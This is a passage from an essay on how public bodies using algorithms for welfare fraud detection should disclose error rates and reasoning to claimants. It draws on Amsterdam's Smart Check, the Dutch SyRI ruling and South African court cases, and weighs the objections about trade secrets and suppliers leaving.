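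Suppliers will say that disclosure reveals their trade secrets, and officials will say that it helps people cheat. Both concerns are sometimes valid. If claimants learn that the program looks for deposits above €500, some will arrange to receive €490. But the figures in the table wouldn't help anyone cheat, and they alone would let claimants argue about most of what matters.

An adviser can examine the more sensitive material in confidence. In a dispute between the City of Cape Town and the national roads agency, people who received the agency's documents had to sign confidentiality undertakings. The Western Cape High Court noted that judges had imposed similar restrictions in special circumstances. The Supreme Court of Appeal later refused to let the agency keep the court papers from the public, so an organisation can't rely on secrecy once a case begins. The adviser should be free to tell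 claimants her conclusions, even if she cannot show them the documents.

When journalists investigated Smart Check, Amsterdam gave them the models and documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing data on real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, they sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. An adviser could test a supplier's program in the same way, without getting a copy of it.

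Judges already decide whether officials have given adequate reasons on subjects such as medicine and engineering, though they are not statisticians and their mistakes could affect thousands of people. They have also ruled on software. The Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud by combining personal data from many databases. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how civil rights groups challenged SyRI in court. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled, without having to design a better system, that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

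Judges can also trust officials too much. In Joe Slovo, they accepted officials' claim that the site had to be empty, but the authorities later abandoned that claim. If officials make a similar claim about software, such as that the supplier can't change the threshold, the judge should be able to appoint an independent expert to test it.

### People who would have benefited, and firms that might leave

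Stopping a program can also hurt people, as O'Regan thought delay would at Joe Slovo. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who had their own biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the program, told the journalists that going back to them was also a decision, although it did not look like one. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed it.

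This objection is strong and should change the duty. The city should have to publish the error rates of its current method next to the program's, so that claimants can see what they would keep if they rejected the program. They may still reject it. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that her group had always known the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living.

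The duty can also be lighter for uses that only help people. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a program could still invade privacy, but it would not take away anyone's income, so notice and a way to object might be enough. In the example, the city could start using the program to approve straightforward claims faster while still discussing how to use it for investigations. It would have to make sure the people left in the slow queue were not simply the ones the program would have flagged.

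Finally, firms may go elsewhere. Reuters' *South Africa's top court blocks Shell's Wild Coast exploration plans* (2026) reported that a series of court cases had discouraged investors and delayed offshore exploration. AI suppliers can leave more easily than oil companies because they have no ships or wells to move. The risk is greater for small countries, since a supplier may decide that their markets are not worth the effort of complying.

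But the organisations that would owe the main duty mostly can't leave. A welfare agency has to serve local residents, and a hospital treats nearby patients. A supplier that refuses to disclose its error rates loses a customer, and the city can buy from a competitor or build its own program, as Amsterdam did. If only one supplier has a useful product and it insists on secrecy, the city will have to choose between the product and the duty, and the city should tell claimants which proposals it rejected for that reason.
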